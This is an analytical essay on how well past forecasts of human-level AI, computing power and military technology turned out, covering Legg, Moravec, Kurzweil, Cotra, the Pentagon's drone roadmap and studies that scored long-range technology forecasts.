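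Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, challenged Legg's 90% range in the comments under the 2009 post. He argued that people with similar knowledge of AI and neuroscience gave very different dates, so Legg needed to explain why they were wrong before he could be so confident. Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT as an expert who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed all the relevant fields had roughly similar estimates, but admitted that this was "quite likely a selection bias". He wrote of Tenenbaum, "Let's hope that he's right." Shulman's argument was stronger, because if equally informed people disagreed by decades, an 18-year range was too narrow unless Legg knew something they didn't. Legg's main evidence was that his acquaintances agreed with him.

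In 2009 Legg guessed that within ten years methods such as deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning, would produce models powerful enough to do the job of the brain's cortex in an AGI. He picked the right family of methods but expected them to become that powerful too soon. By 2019 language models could write fairly coherent paragraphs, though researchers had built them with a newer kind of neural network that he had not listed.

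At the end of 2011, Legg also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato came close in May 2022. This single network played video games, captioned pictures, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm, but it could not process sound. Counting Gato as the predicted system gives a delay ratio of 1.3, right at the edge of the hit window. Legg co-founded DeepMind, so he was partly forecasting his own work.

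Legg now defines AGI more carefully. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* explains that by "minimal AGI" he means an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, while "full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. He would accept a system as minimal AGI if it passed tests of all the typical tasks and teams of people with full access then searched it for months without finding a weak point. On 25 November 2026, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

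Legg's new forecast is much bolder than his old one. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the old log-normal curve gives it only a 12% chance of arriving in 2027. Evidently, Legg has learned a lot from recent progress, or minimal AGI is an easier target than what he had in mind in 2009, or both. He also assumes that machines will master ordinary tasks first and exceptional ones three to six years later, but in mathematics they have already managed the exceptional ones.

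### Shorter and longer dates

Ben Goertzel, one of the organisers of the AGI-09 survey, was among the most optimistic researchers of the decade. In a 2006 talk he argued that ten years might be enough to get well past human-level AI if people really tried. If that condition is ignored, his forecast has a delay ratio of at least 2.0. The conditional claim went largely untested, because Goertzel's own projects never had large budgets.

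The respondent who blogged about the AGI-09 survey was just as hopeful. He thought a well-designed ten-year project costing $2–4 billion would "almost certainly" succeed, but added that the government would have trouble knowing which people to fund. By 2020, companies had spent more than that on AI research without achieving human-level AI. Like many conditional forecasts, his is hard to test, because he could reply that the companies hired the wrong people.

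The sceptics' dates are mostly still in the future. Five participants in the original 1956 Dartmouth project returned for the anniversary, and they disagreed about the future of AI. John McCarthy, who had chosen the name "artificial intelligence", thought human-level AI was likely by 2056 but not certain. Oliver Selfridge thought computers would be planning and dealing with feelings by then but would not have reached human level. Trenchard More considered it very unlikely that machines would ever match human imagination. Ray Solomonoff said that really smart machines were not far off.

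The economist Robin Hanson got the longest estimate by asking about past progress. From about 2012, he asked around ten AI experts how far their own specialities had moved towards human ability in the past 20 years. About half answered 5–10%. At a constant pace, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Only one of the six experts who commented on acceleration had seen any. The advantage of this method is that people report on what they know, but it assumes that progress stays constant. Progress in language and mathematics sped up enormously soon afterwards, and an estimate of centuries now looks far too long.

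### Did experts know more than other people?

Armstrong and Sotala concluded in 2012 that they did not. They started from 257 published statements about AI that two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong converted each date to a single year, using the midpoint of any range.

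Experts' predictions often differed by 50 years. About a third of them (21 of 62) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that experts added nothing. They also found little support for the popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

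Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was made, in which "expert authority" meant an appeal to expert intuition without other reasons. Kurzweil, Moravec and Rodney Brooks therefore each counted as experts when they gave no reasons and as non-experts when they did. Goertzel was classed as a non-expert and Brad Darrach, a journalist, as an expert. Sotala (2016), in a note also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error and pointed out that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

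Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them. The shares were:

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The old joke that AI is always 20 years away fits AGI researchers and futurists quite well, but not the rest of the field. It didn't always fit earlier computer scientists either. When Donald Michie polled 67 of them in 1972, their median answer was 50 years, or 2022.

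AI Impacts also cleaned the data, removing duplicates, survey results and statements that were not about general AI, and adding a few missing predictions, which left 65. For predictions made since 2000, the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a median of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. These are years by which the speaker thought AI more likely than not, and a speaker may privately have expected it sooner. The 18-year gap is rough because there are only 13 people in one group and 16 in the other. Even so, it suggests that much of the difference between the surveys came from who answered them. People who volunteered a date in public also tended to name one about a decade earlier than similar people did in surveys, perhaps because surprising dates attract more attention.

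One of Armstrong and Sotala's arguments has held up better than their statistics. They argued that people can forecast progress fairly well when it depends on steady work, but not when it needs new insights. Their example of an unpredictable insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought was probably not imminent because the problem had been open for so long. The proof took another 14 years, and AI helped to find it.

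### What can be scored before human-level AI arrives?

Legg's date of 2025 counts as a hit if human-level AI arrives by 2029, the AGI-09 median of 2040 if it arrives between 2031 and 2049, and Bainbridge's date of 2085 if it arrives between 2061 and 2109. These windows do not overlap, so at most one of the three dates can be a hit under any single definition of arrival.

Until human-level AI arrives, scores based on arrival favour the sceptics. If it does not exist by the end of 2026, Legg's 44% forecast for that date will get a Brier score of 0.19, and a forecast of "never" will get a perfect 0. If it arrives in 2028, Legg's 57% forecast for the end of that year will also score 0.19, but "never" will score 1, the worst possible score.

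Present-day forecasts can't settle the matter either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Together these figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050, a later forecast than the AGI-09 respondents gave in 2009. But the panel's definition requires AI to do at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in desk jobs, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A machine could pass a Turing test or prove a famous theorem long before it met that standard.

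Intermediate milestones are the best evidence available, and they favour the people with earlier dates. But it would be a mistake to pick out Legg now and treat his record as proof that such forecasts work. Suppose that 50 people each name a year without any skill, and that each has a 5% chance of landing close to the right one. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

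Among so many forecasters, someone would almost certainly look right by chance. Legg deserves a little more credit than a lucky guesser because he published his probabilities in advance and kept the same date for over a decade, whereas a forecast of "20 years" repeated every year can never be tested. But many other AGI researchers also expected human-level AI in the 2020s or 2030s, and Goertzel, who belonged to the same small community and shared many of its assumptions, was at least ten years too early. A fairer test is to compare the 13 AGI researchers with the 16 other AI researchers in the cleaned data, because AI Impacts grouped them before anyone knew who would be right. If human-level AI arrives before about 2042, the AGI researchers' median will have been closer.

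## Did growth in computing power predict machine intelligence?

Computers became faster at about the pace that most forecasters expected, but human-level AI did not arrive along with the faster hardware. A supercomputer reached Hans Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed in 2005, twenty years before language models passed a five-minute Turing test. Modern AI depends on enormous computing power, so the forecasters were right that speed mattered, but they had no reliable way to tell how much computing power would be needed by programs that had not yet been invented.

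### From the retina to a date

People who forecast AI from hardware first estimated how fast a computer must be to match a human brain, a quantity called brain-equivalent computing. They then extended the trend in computer prices to the date when a machine that fast would be affordable, and expected human-level AI around then.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood it fairly well, and robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it processes about ten images a second. A program needed about 100 instructions to make one such detection, so matching the retina would take

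$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}$$

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying by that gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec later repeated the calculation by weight and got 75 million MIPS before rounding, according to a Foresight Institute presentation.

Scaling by volume is the weakest step, because it assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. The retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion, and scaling by that ratio would give only 10¹² instructions a second, a hundredth of Moravec's 10¹⁴. Moravec's estimate also rose a hundredfold over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled estimating 10¹² in the 1970s from the brain's switching operations and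 10¹³ in the 1980s from the retina, before settling on 10¹⁴.

Moravec thought that chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each. That made Deep Blue equivalent, at chess, to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, or one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply about one-thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which would explain why the two were evenly matched. But nobody had measured that fraction, and one three-hundredth would have seemed just as plausible if Deep Blue had been ten times slower.

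Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by assuming 100 trillion connections between neurons, each doing 200 calculations a second. The total is 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's estimate. In his 1999 book he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing in 2019. Computerwoche lists a slightly less demanding version of this forecast, with $1,000 buying 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2020.

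Grace (2015) cites a still higher estimate, by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of 10¹⁸ operations a second to simulate the brain as a network of spiking neurons. They wanted to copy what each neuron does, while Moravec wanted efficient programs that would do the same work as large groups of neurons. His figure works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he said was probably too few to simulate one.

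To get a date, let $B$ be the brain's speed, $S$ the speed that a fixed sum of money buys in year $t_0$, and $T$ the number of years that speed takes to double. The two meet in year

$$t = t_0 + T \log_2 \frac{B}{S}$$

The computers available to AI researchers in 1998 ran at about 500 MIPS, 17.6 doublings short of Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed. Moravec believed that speeds were then doubling every year, which would close the gap in about 2016. Doubling every 18 months would close it in 2024, and doubling every two years would close it in 2033. Kurzweil's figure for the brain adds another 7.6 doublings, or 8 to 15 years depending on the doubling time. Moravec allowed more time than annual doubling required, writing that home computers would reach the brain's speed before 2030.

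### The Pentagon's version

In its 2005 roadmap for unmanned aircraft, the Office of the Secretary of Defense applied this reasoning to replacing pilots. The planners wrote that human abilities were "generally agreed" to equal 100 million MIPS of speed and 100 million megabytes of memory. They named no source, but both numbers match those in Moravec's 1998 paper. He calculated the memory figure by allowing one byte for each of 100 trillion connections. The numbers were not generally agreed, since Kurzweil's estimate was 200 times higher.

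The planners thought that supercomputers were within a factor of ten of the brain's speed and could match it by about 2015. They expected a processor that fast to cost about $10,000 by 2030. They also forecast that in 2025–30 a PC-sized computer for use in aircraft would match the brain's speed and memory. They thought a combat drone could then download the equivalent of Top Gun, the Navy's fighter school, in seconds.

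The forecasters treated a processor as fast as the human brain as necessary for a machine that could think, remember and adapt as well as a pilot. But the Global Hawk could already fly whole missions by itself, so a much slower computer could do much of a pilot's job. Doing the rest would require software that nobody had written, even on a very fast computer.

### The forecasts and the machines

| Forecast (operations per second) | Date given | What real machines did | Result |
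|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ in a supercomputer (roadmap, 2005) | About 2015 | IBM's BlueGene/L reached 1.4 × 10¹⁴ in June 2005 | Ten years early |
| 10¹⁴ for about $10,000 (roadmap, 2005) | 2030 | Three graphics cards costing $4,500 in total reached 1.1 × 10¹⁴ in 2020 | Ten years early |
| 10¹⁴ in a home computer (Moravec, 1998) | Before 2030 | A $999 graphics card reached about half of this in 2025, and all of it in less precise arithmetic | Roughly on time |
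| 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 (Kurzweil, 1999) | 2019 | A $1,200 graphics card managed 1.4 × 10¹³ | Too slow by a factor of about 1,400 |
| 10¹⁸ in a supercomputer (Legg, 2009) | 2020 | Japan's Fugaku reached 4.4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020, and the American Frontier 1.1 × 10¹⁸ in 2022 | Two years late |

The supercomputer BlueGene/L passed the roadmap's estimate of the human brain's computing power about two months before the Pentagon released the roadmap. By 2015 the fastest supercomputer was about 340 times faster than that estimate. The $10,000 forecast came true too early, with a delay ratio of 0.6, so it counts as a miss under the 30% rule.

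The planners were also too pessimistic about silicon chips. They described features of 0.1 micron as the limit of current manufacturing methods, but Intel had been selling chips with 0.09-micron features since early 2004. They suggested that molecular or quantum components might replace silicon, and Moravec had expected quantum components to help within about a decade, but chipmakers kept improving silicon.

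Moravec's original date for when home computers would match the brain was better than his revised one. By 2009 he thought costs were falling more slowly and computers would need another 20 or 30 years to catch up. Grace found in 2015 that hardware prices were still in line with his earlier estimates.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2019 failed even when measured in low-precision operations, the most favourable measure. The graphics card in the table could do about 10¹⁴ of these a second, nearly 200 times too few. The $999 card from 2025 also fell well short, so the delay ratio is already about 1.35 and rising.

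Legg's 2020 forecast came close, with a delay ratio of about 1.2. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he also expected supercomputers to be heading for 10²⁰ operations a second before 2030. The fastest machine on the standard ranking reached 1.8 × 10¹⁸ in November 2025, so reaching 10²⁰ would require a 55-fold increase in about four years. Progress on that ranking has been much slower, taking about 16 years for a thousandfold gain. But the 100,000 graphics processors that xAI installed in Memphis in 2024 had a theoretical peak of about 10²⁰ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that AI uses. Legg's supercomputer forecast therefore looks too optimistic by the ranking's measure, but too cautious if 16-bit operations count.

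### Why instructions and operations are different

Moravec and the Pentagon counted instructions, but the table compares their figures with counts of floating-point operations. An instruction is a single command to a processor, such as to fetch a number from memory, compare two numbers or jump to another part of the program. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. There is no fixed ratio between the two, because many instructions do no arithmetic, while one instruction on a modern graphics card can start hundreds of multiplications.

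Whether Moravec was right about home computers depends on whether the comparison uses the processor or the graphics card. An ordinary processor with 16 cores, each running at 5 billion cycles a second and completing four instructions per cycle, executes about 3 × 10¹¹ instructions a second. That is about 1/300 of Moravec's estimate for the human brain, so by a strict count of instructions, home computers will almost certainly not reach his estimate by 2030. The graphics card is the fairer comparison because he based his estimate on image processing, in which a program repeats the same simple arithmetic for every part of a picture, and graphics cards are good at this kind of work.

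Measured speed also depends on numerical precision. Legg used scores from LINPACK, a test in which a computer solves a huge set of equations with 64-bit numbers. AI programs can work with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and a chip can process many more of those per second. Some machines are fast at only one task. Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only about 1,000 for anything else.

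The forecasts of memory were much less accurate than those of speed. One hundred million megabytes is 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the working memory of a home computer with 32 gigabytes. Moravec noticed that computers usually had about one megabyte for each MIPS and thought that brains followed the same rule, but graphics cards don't follow it. PC-sized computers now have the speed of the brain the Pentagon forecast for aircraft, if arithmetic counts, but they don't have its memory.

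### Did intelligence follow the hardware?

A hardware forecast can be right while the AI forecast attached to it is wrong. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) begins with Moravec's 1988 projection of human-level AI in about 2010. By that year, supercomputers far exceeded his estimate of the brain's computing power. If human-level AI still does not exist at the end of 2026, the projection will have a delay ratio of at least 1.7 (38 years elapsed against 22 forecast).

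Moravec had serious evidence that slow computers were holding AI back. A vision program could follow a white line with 1 MIPS, a more complicated patch of grey with 10, and a road with 100. From 1960 to 1990, most AI researchers had only about 1 MIPS, because their budgets shrank as computers became cheaper. Their computers then doubled in speed every year, and programs began to recognise speech and drive long distances. In 1996 a theorem-proving program on a 50-MIPS computer solved an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years.

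This shows that slow computers can prevent progress, but not that fast ones are enough. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, had argued that existing computers were sufficient for human-level intelligence and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil accepted that software was the more disputed half of his case. Legg went further in 2009, writing that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, so the "main question" was whether researchers could find the right algorithms.

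Legg also saw that faster computers help researchers search for good algorithms and let them use inefficient ones. He had read a paper in which graphics cards trained deep belief networks about 100 times faster than ordinary processors. Three years later, a neural network trained on two gaming cards was a large advance in recognising photographs. Together the cards did about 3 × 10¹² operations a second, one-thirtieth of Moravec's threshold, and nothing special happened when computers reached the threshold itself.

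Moravec's earlier reasoning could explain why BlueGene/L did not produce a mind in 2005. He had argued that nobody would use a $20 million computer to imitate one person when there were already plenty of people, so AI would have to wait for cheap machines. Companies now spend far more than $20 million on AI because they can copy a trained model for millions of customers. Moravec foresaw part of this, since he expected manufacturers to train programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those in the robots, then copy the results into every robot.

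His date did not account for the computation needed for training, which is very large. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so by Moravec's estimate of the brain, a person aged 30 has used about 10²³ operations to learn everything they know. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations has used 1,000 times as many, but only five times as many by Kurzweil's estimate and a tenth as many by Sandberg and Bostrom's.

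### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that comparing computers' speed with the brain's cannot predict when AI will arrive, because an artificial mind need not work like a brain. The computing power a task requires depends on the algorithm. A machine might need a million times the brain's speed with a poor algorithm, or less than the brain's speed with a very good one. Nobody knew which algorithm would work, so even an exact figure for the brain's speed would not have fixed the date. Yudkowsky noted that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to appear once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

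Yudkowsky mainly criticized a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She used the brain as a guide to how large a model might have to be, and estimated the computing needed to train it. She gave weight to several possible requirements, which made her argument more careful than Moravec's. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) gives her results as a 10% chance of AI that transforms the world by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky expected it sooner, and had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

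Cotra's defenders replied that she was setting rough limits on the date and did not need to know the final algorithm. If existing methods could produce powerful AI with a certain amount of computing, a better method could only bring the date forward. This is a good answer if existing methods would work at that scale. The argument also makes the estimate more useful as a latest plausible date than as a best guess, and readers mostly remembered 2052 as a best guess.

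Cotra's general approach has held up better than her date. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander credits her with foreseeing that larger models would keep improving, but no longer considers a forecast centred on the 2050s plausible. Yudkowsky's objection looks right about the date, but someone who ignored computing power in 2020 would have missed the main reason for the boom that followed.

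### How much came from better algorithms?

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two or three years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a much faster rate. They put 179 models on one scale of ability by combining their scores on 38 tests, then related each model's ability $C$ to the number of operations $F$ in its training:

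$$C = k \log F + b$$

The slope $k$ measures how much ability rises with extra computing, and $b$ measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate $k$, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta, each trained by a single recipe. They got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a fixed level of ability fell each year by a factor of

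$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

Over five years, a sixfold annual gain compounds to nearly 8,000-fold, while halving the computing requirement every two and a half years yields only a fourfold gain. A forecaster who predicted chip prices perfectly could therefore still be off by decades if they assumed the wrong rate of improvement in algorithms.

The estimate of six is very uncertain, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. The estimate from the newest Meta family alone is 20, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why it differed so much from the others. They also estimated that leading models gained 0.55 units of ability a year, and that algorithms would have supplied about 0.3 of those units with computing power held constant. That share is a little over half, but it could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

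Anthropic's evidence points towards the upper part of that range. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Vladimir Nesov, replying to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that "most" does not rule out the very largest models having used more.

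Kaplan also published figures on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training. Three versions of Claude Sonnet released between June 2024 and February 2025 had almost the same loss, but their scores on a general index of ability rose from 130 to 140.5, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on tasks by rewarding good answers. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computing power.

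Dividing the credit between algorithms and hardware may not make sense, because some algorithms make a big difference only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵, so a researcher with a small computer would hardly notice the gain. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas, most of which fail. This is why Kaplan could say that algorithms had contributed more than larger training runs and still call computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

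## Which forecasting methods and reference classes did best?

Forecasters did best when they extended the trend in a quantity people already measured, such as computer speed, and predicted only that quantity. Experts were fairly good at predicting which technologies would work but poor at predicting when. Two well-known studies of long-range forecasts report success rates of 76% and 14%, but differences in their scoring rules may account for half or more of that gap. There is little evidence for ranking the methods, because forecasters who used different methods usually predicted different things.

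### Why one study found 76% and another 14%

Kott and Perconti took forecasts for about 2020 from five works published between 1991 and 2000, reduced them to 81 statements and asked ten senior Army scientists to judge their accuracy. The judges could skip subjects outside their fields, so each statement had between four and ten judges. Where the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the subject best. The average score was 0.76 out of 1.

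Their test was lenient, since a fully tested prototype in any advanced country was enough. O'Hanlon had forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, and six of the eight judges gave that statement full marks, although no army had replaced its crewed tanks. Partial credit made much less difference. The published counts imply that between 56 and 59 of the 81 statements earned full credit, so the score would still have been about 70% without partial credit.

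Kott and Perconti also tried counting a forecast as correct if it pointed to an area of research that had advanced and was still active, which raised the figure to 89%. This is a poor test of a dated forecast, because a technology can stay promising for fifty years. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) recommended such forecasts to NATO and put their accuracy at "76% or better".

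Fye and colleagues got far lower figures than Kott and Perconti. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. Longer horizons can't explain the difference between the two studies, because Fye and colleagues dropped forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, while most of Kott and Perconti's ran for 20 years or more.

Scoring rules can explain a lot of the difference between the two studies' results. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a miss if the technology arrived early by more than 30% of the forecast's length, whereas Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020. For example, O'Hanlon's 2000 book forecast a radar-guided missile that could attack precisely in bad weather, and Britain's Brimstone entered service in 2005. The forecast earns full credit under Kott and Perconti's rule. Under Fye and colleagues' rule, a 20-year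 forecast made in 2000 had to come true between 2014 and 2026, so it fails because Brimstone arrived nine years too early.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that every technology has the same chance of arriving in each year until it does arrive, and that 76% arrive by the forecast date. The share still missing at a delay ratio of $r$ is then $0.24^r$, and the share that arrives inside the 30% window is

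$$0.24^{0.7} - 0.24^{1.3} \approx 0.37 - 0.16 = 0.21$$

The same forecasts would score 76% by one rule and 21% by the other, which accounts for 55 of the 62 percentage points between the two studies. If arrivals were spread evenly over the years instead, the score under the window rule would be 46%, and the choice of rule would account for 30 points. So the choice of rule plausibly explains between half and nine-tenths of the gap. The rest may come from differences in what was forecast or in what each team counted as an arrival.

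A score of 0.76 therefore gives very little information about timing. A planner who read it as a 76% chance that a given system would appear around 2020 could have been wrong by a decade in either direction.

### Are computers easier to forecast?

In Kott and Perconti's results, the 38 statements about information technologies averaged 0.87 and the 43 about physical ones averaged 0.65. Forecasts about sensors did best, at 0.95, and those about weapons that fire at visible targets, such as lasers and electromagnetic guns, did worst, at 0.50.

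Kott and Perconti calculated that the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was 0.4% or 3.5%, depending on whether half-right forecasts counted as correct. But this calculation assumes that the 38 statements were independent, and many were versions of the same idea, so they amount to far fewer than 38 separate tests. In several of those about command and control, a network would connect everything on the battlefield, the shared picture would refresh about every 20 seconds, or commanders would order attacks by clicking on icons. Once armies had a working network, most of these were likely to come true together.

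An older set of forecasts shows the same pattern. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel rate them. The panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication to be right, but less than half in every other field. Albright's explanation was that computing power had been growing and its cost falling for years before 1967, so forecasters could see where it was heading.

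Albright's panel of eight experts rated the forecasts on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. They gave their best ratings to forecasts such as cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Overall, about 45% of the forecasts were accurate.

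Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts on their main list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker, and used their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, as evidence. Kahn and Wiener described those as even bets, give or take a factor of five, which allows odds of up to 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. They must then have thought the 100 innovations were more than 83% likely, so they were badly overconfident.

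Computing forecasts no longer rank first when graders also count what the forecasters left out. Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008), in *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*, asked the Army's senior scientists to grade a 1992 study that looked about 15 years ahead. The scientists gave its 104 topics roughly a C overall. They gave the section on computers, AI and robotics a C, and biotechnology and materials a B each. The study left out the World Wide Web, search engines and the spread of wireless communication. It predicted that military robots would develop from smart mines, and left out the small robots that soldiers came to use against roadside bombs and in caves.

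This weakens the finding that information technologies are easier to forecast, because Kott and Perconti did not account for omissions in their figure of 0.87.

A forecast's grade also depends on when it is graded. One of the graders' complaints in 2008 was that neural networks had "not taken hold", at least in the Army. The prediction about them had failed as a 15-year forecast. But if an Army official had used the 1992 study to choose research topics and funded neural networks, that choice would have looked very good ten years after the grading.

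### O'Hanlon's 29 ratings

O'Hanlon's forecasts of 2000 are useful because they cover a complete list of 29 military technologies, including the less exciting ones. For each, he considered the physics, read the engineering literature, consulted specialists at weapons laboratories and then predicted how much it would improve by 2020. "Moderate" meant performance gains of up to a couple of tens of percent, "high" meant perhaps 50 to 100%, and "revolutionary" meant that armed forces could do important tasks they could not attempt before.

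O'Hanlon graded the list again in 2018. He kept both "revolutionary" ratings, for computer hardware and software, and 17 of the 19 "moderate" ratings, raising only missiles and radar to "high". He changed all eight "high" ratings, lowering chemical sensors, biological sensors, radio communications, laser communications, radio-frequency weapons, nonlethal weapons and biological weapons to "moderate" and raising robotics to "revolutionary".

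The original ratings therefore matched the later grades in 19 of 29 cases (66%). Rating everything "moderate" would have matched 24 (83%), and rating the two kinds of computing "revolutionary" and everything else "moderate" would have matched 26 (90%). Counting matches treats all errors as equal, though missing the computer revolution would have been much worse than overrating laser communications. Still, O'Hanlon's detailed research into the middle category made the forecast worse than a crude rule.

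Most of the technologies that fell from "high" had interesting laboratory work behind them. Around 2000, researchers were exploring detectors that could identify a gas cloud by laser or match a germ's DNA against a database. Eighteen years later, the detectors in the field were still slow, and most could test for only one agent at a time. O'Hanlon had expected research to reach soldiers faster than it did.

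He made the opposite mistake with robotics because he examined the technologies one at a time. Small, cheap computers improved drones and other robots far more than progress in robotics alone would have, and the wars after 2001 gave the armed forces an urgent reason to use them. Neither cause would have shown up in a review of robotics laboratories.

O'Hanlon assigned the new grades himself, and some are debatable. He reports that infrared detectors had up to 100 times as many pixels as 20 years earlier, yet he kept optical and infrared sensors at "moderate" because no improvement in the detector lets infrared light pass through water or metal. An outside grader who looked only at performance might have chosen "high", and a few changes like that would shrink the lazy forecaster's lead.

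### Numbers or experts?

Fye and colleagues recorded nine attributes of each forecast, including the field, country of origin and type of publication, and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods produced more accurate forecasts than qualitative ones.

A larger study from the same research group, which Mullins wrote for the Pentagon in 2012, helps explain this. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055. Numerical trends again gave the best results. Experts predicted the most events that eventually happened, but trends predicted timing better. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal review of old predictions, similarly suggests that futurists judged feasibility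 well but were too optimistic about dates.

Transistor counts show why trends help with dates. In O'Hanlon's figures, the number of transistors on a chip grew from several thousand around 1970 to roughly 10 million in 2000. If "several thousand" means 3,000, that is a 3,300-fold increase in 30 years. At the same rate, the number would grow by the square root of that, about 58-fold, over the next 15 years, reaching 580 million in 2015. The true figure was above 1 billion, but at that pace an error of a factor of two amounts to less than three years.

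A trend is much less useful for predicting something other than what it measures. Ray Kurzweil used the growth of computing to make predictions about household robots, medicine and virtual reality in 2019, and most of them failed. The physicist Michio Kaku, who also relied on exponential progress in computers and biotechnology, did even worse. *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* summarises Dan Luu's comparison of futurists, which gave Kaku an accuracy of 3%. Both men used numbers, but neither had any for how fast hospitals or households would adopt new machines.

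New Space Economy reports that the Pentagon study found forecasts about computers and about autonomous and robotic systems more accurate than those in other fields, but most of the forecasts that gave dates for robot soldiers and robot servants failed. The study did not explain its result. Perhaps the robotics forecasts it examined were mostly about components and factory machines, whose makers publish plenty of figures to forecast from.

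### What past cases would have predicted

A reference class is a group of past cases similar to the one being forecast. Forecasters can use it to see how such cases usually turn out before they consider the details of a particular plan.

For unmanned combat aircraft, the obvious reference class was earlier weapons programmes. Kott and Perconti wrote that a major American programme commonly takes about two decades to go from concept to first operational use, often after ten or more years of scientific work. A forecaster applying those figures in 2000 would have predicted an unmanned combat jet in about 2020, or 2030 if the science was not ready. The first American ones may enter service around 2030, so the later date looks about right, and Congress's date of 2010 was never realistic.

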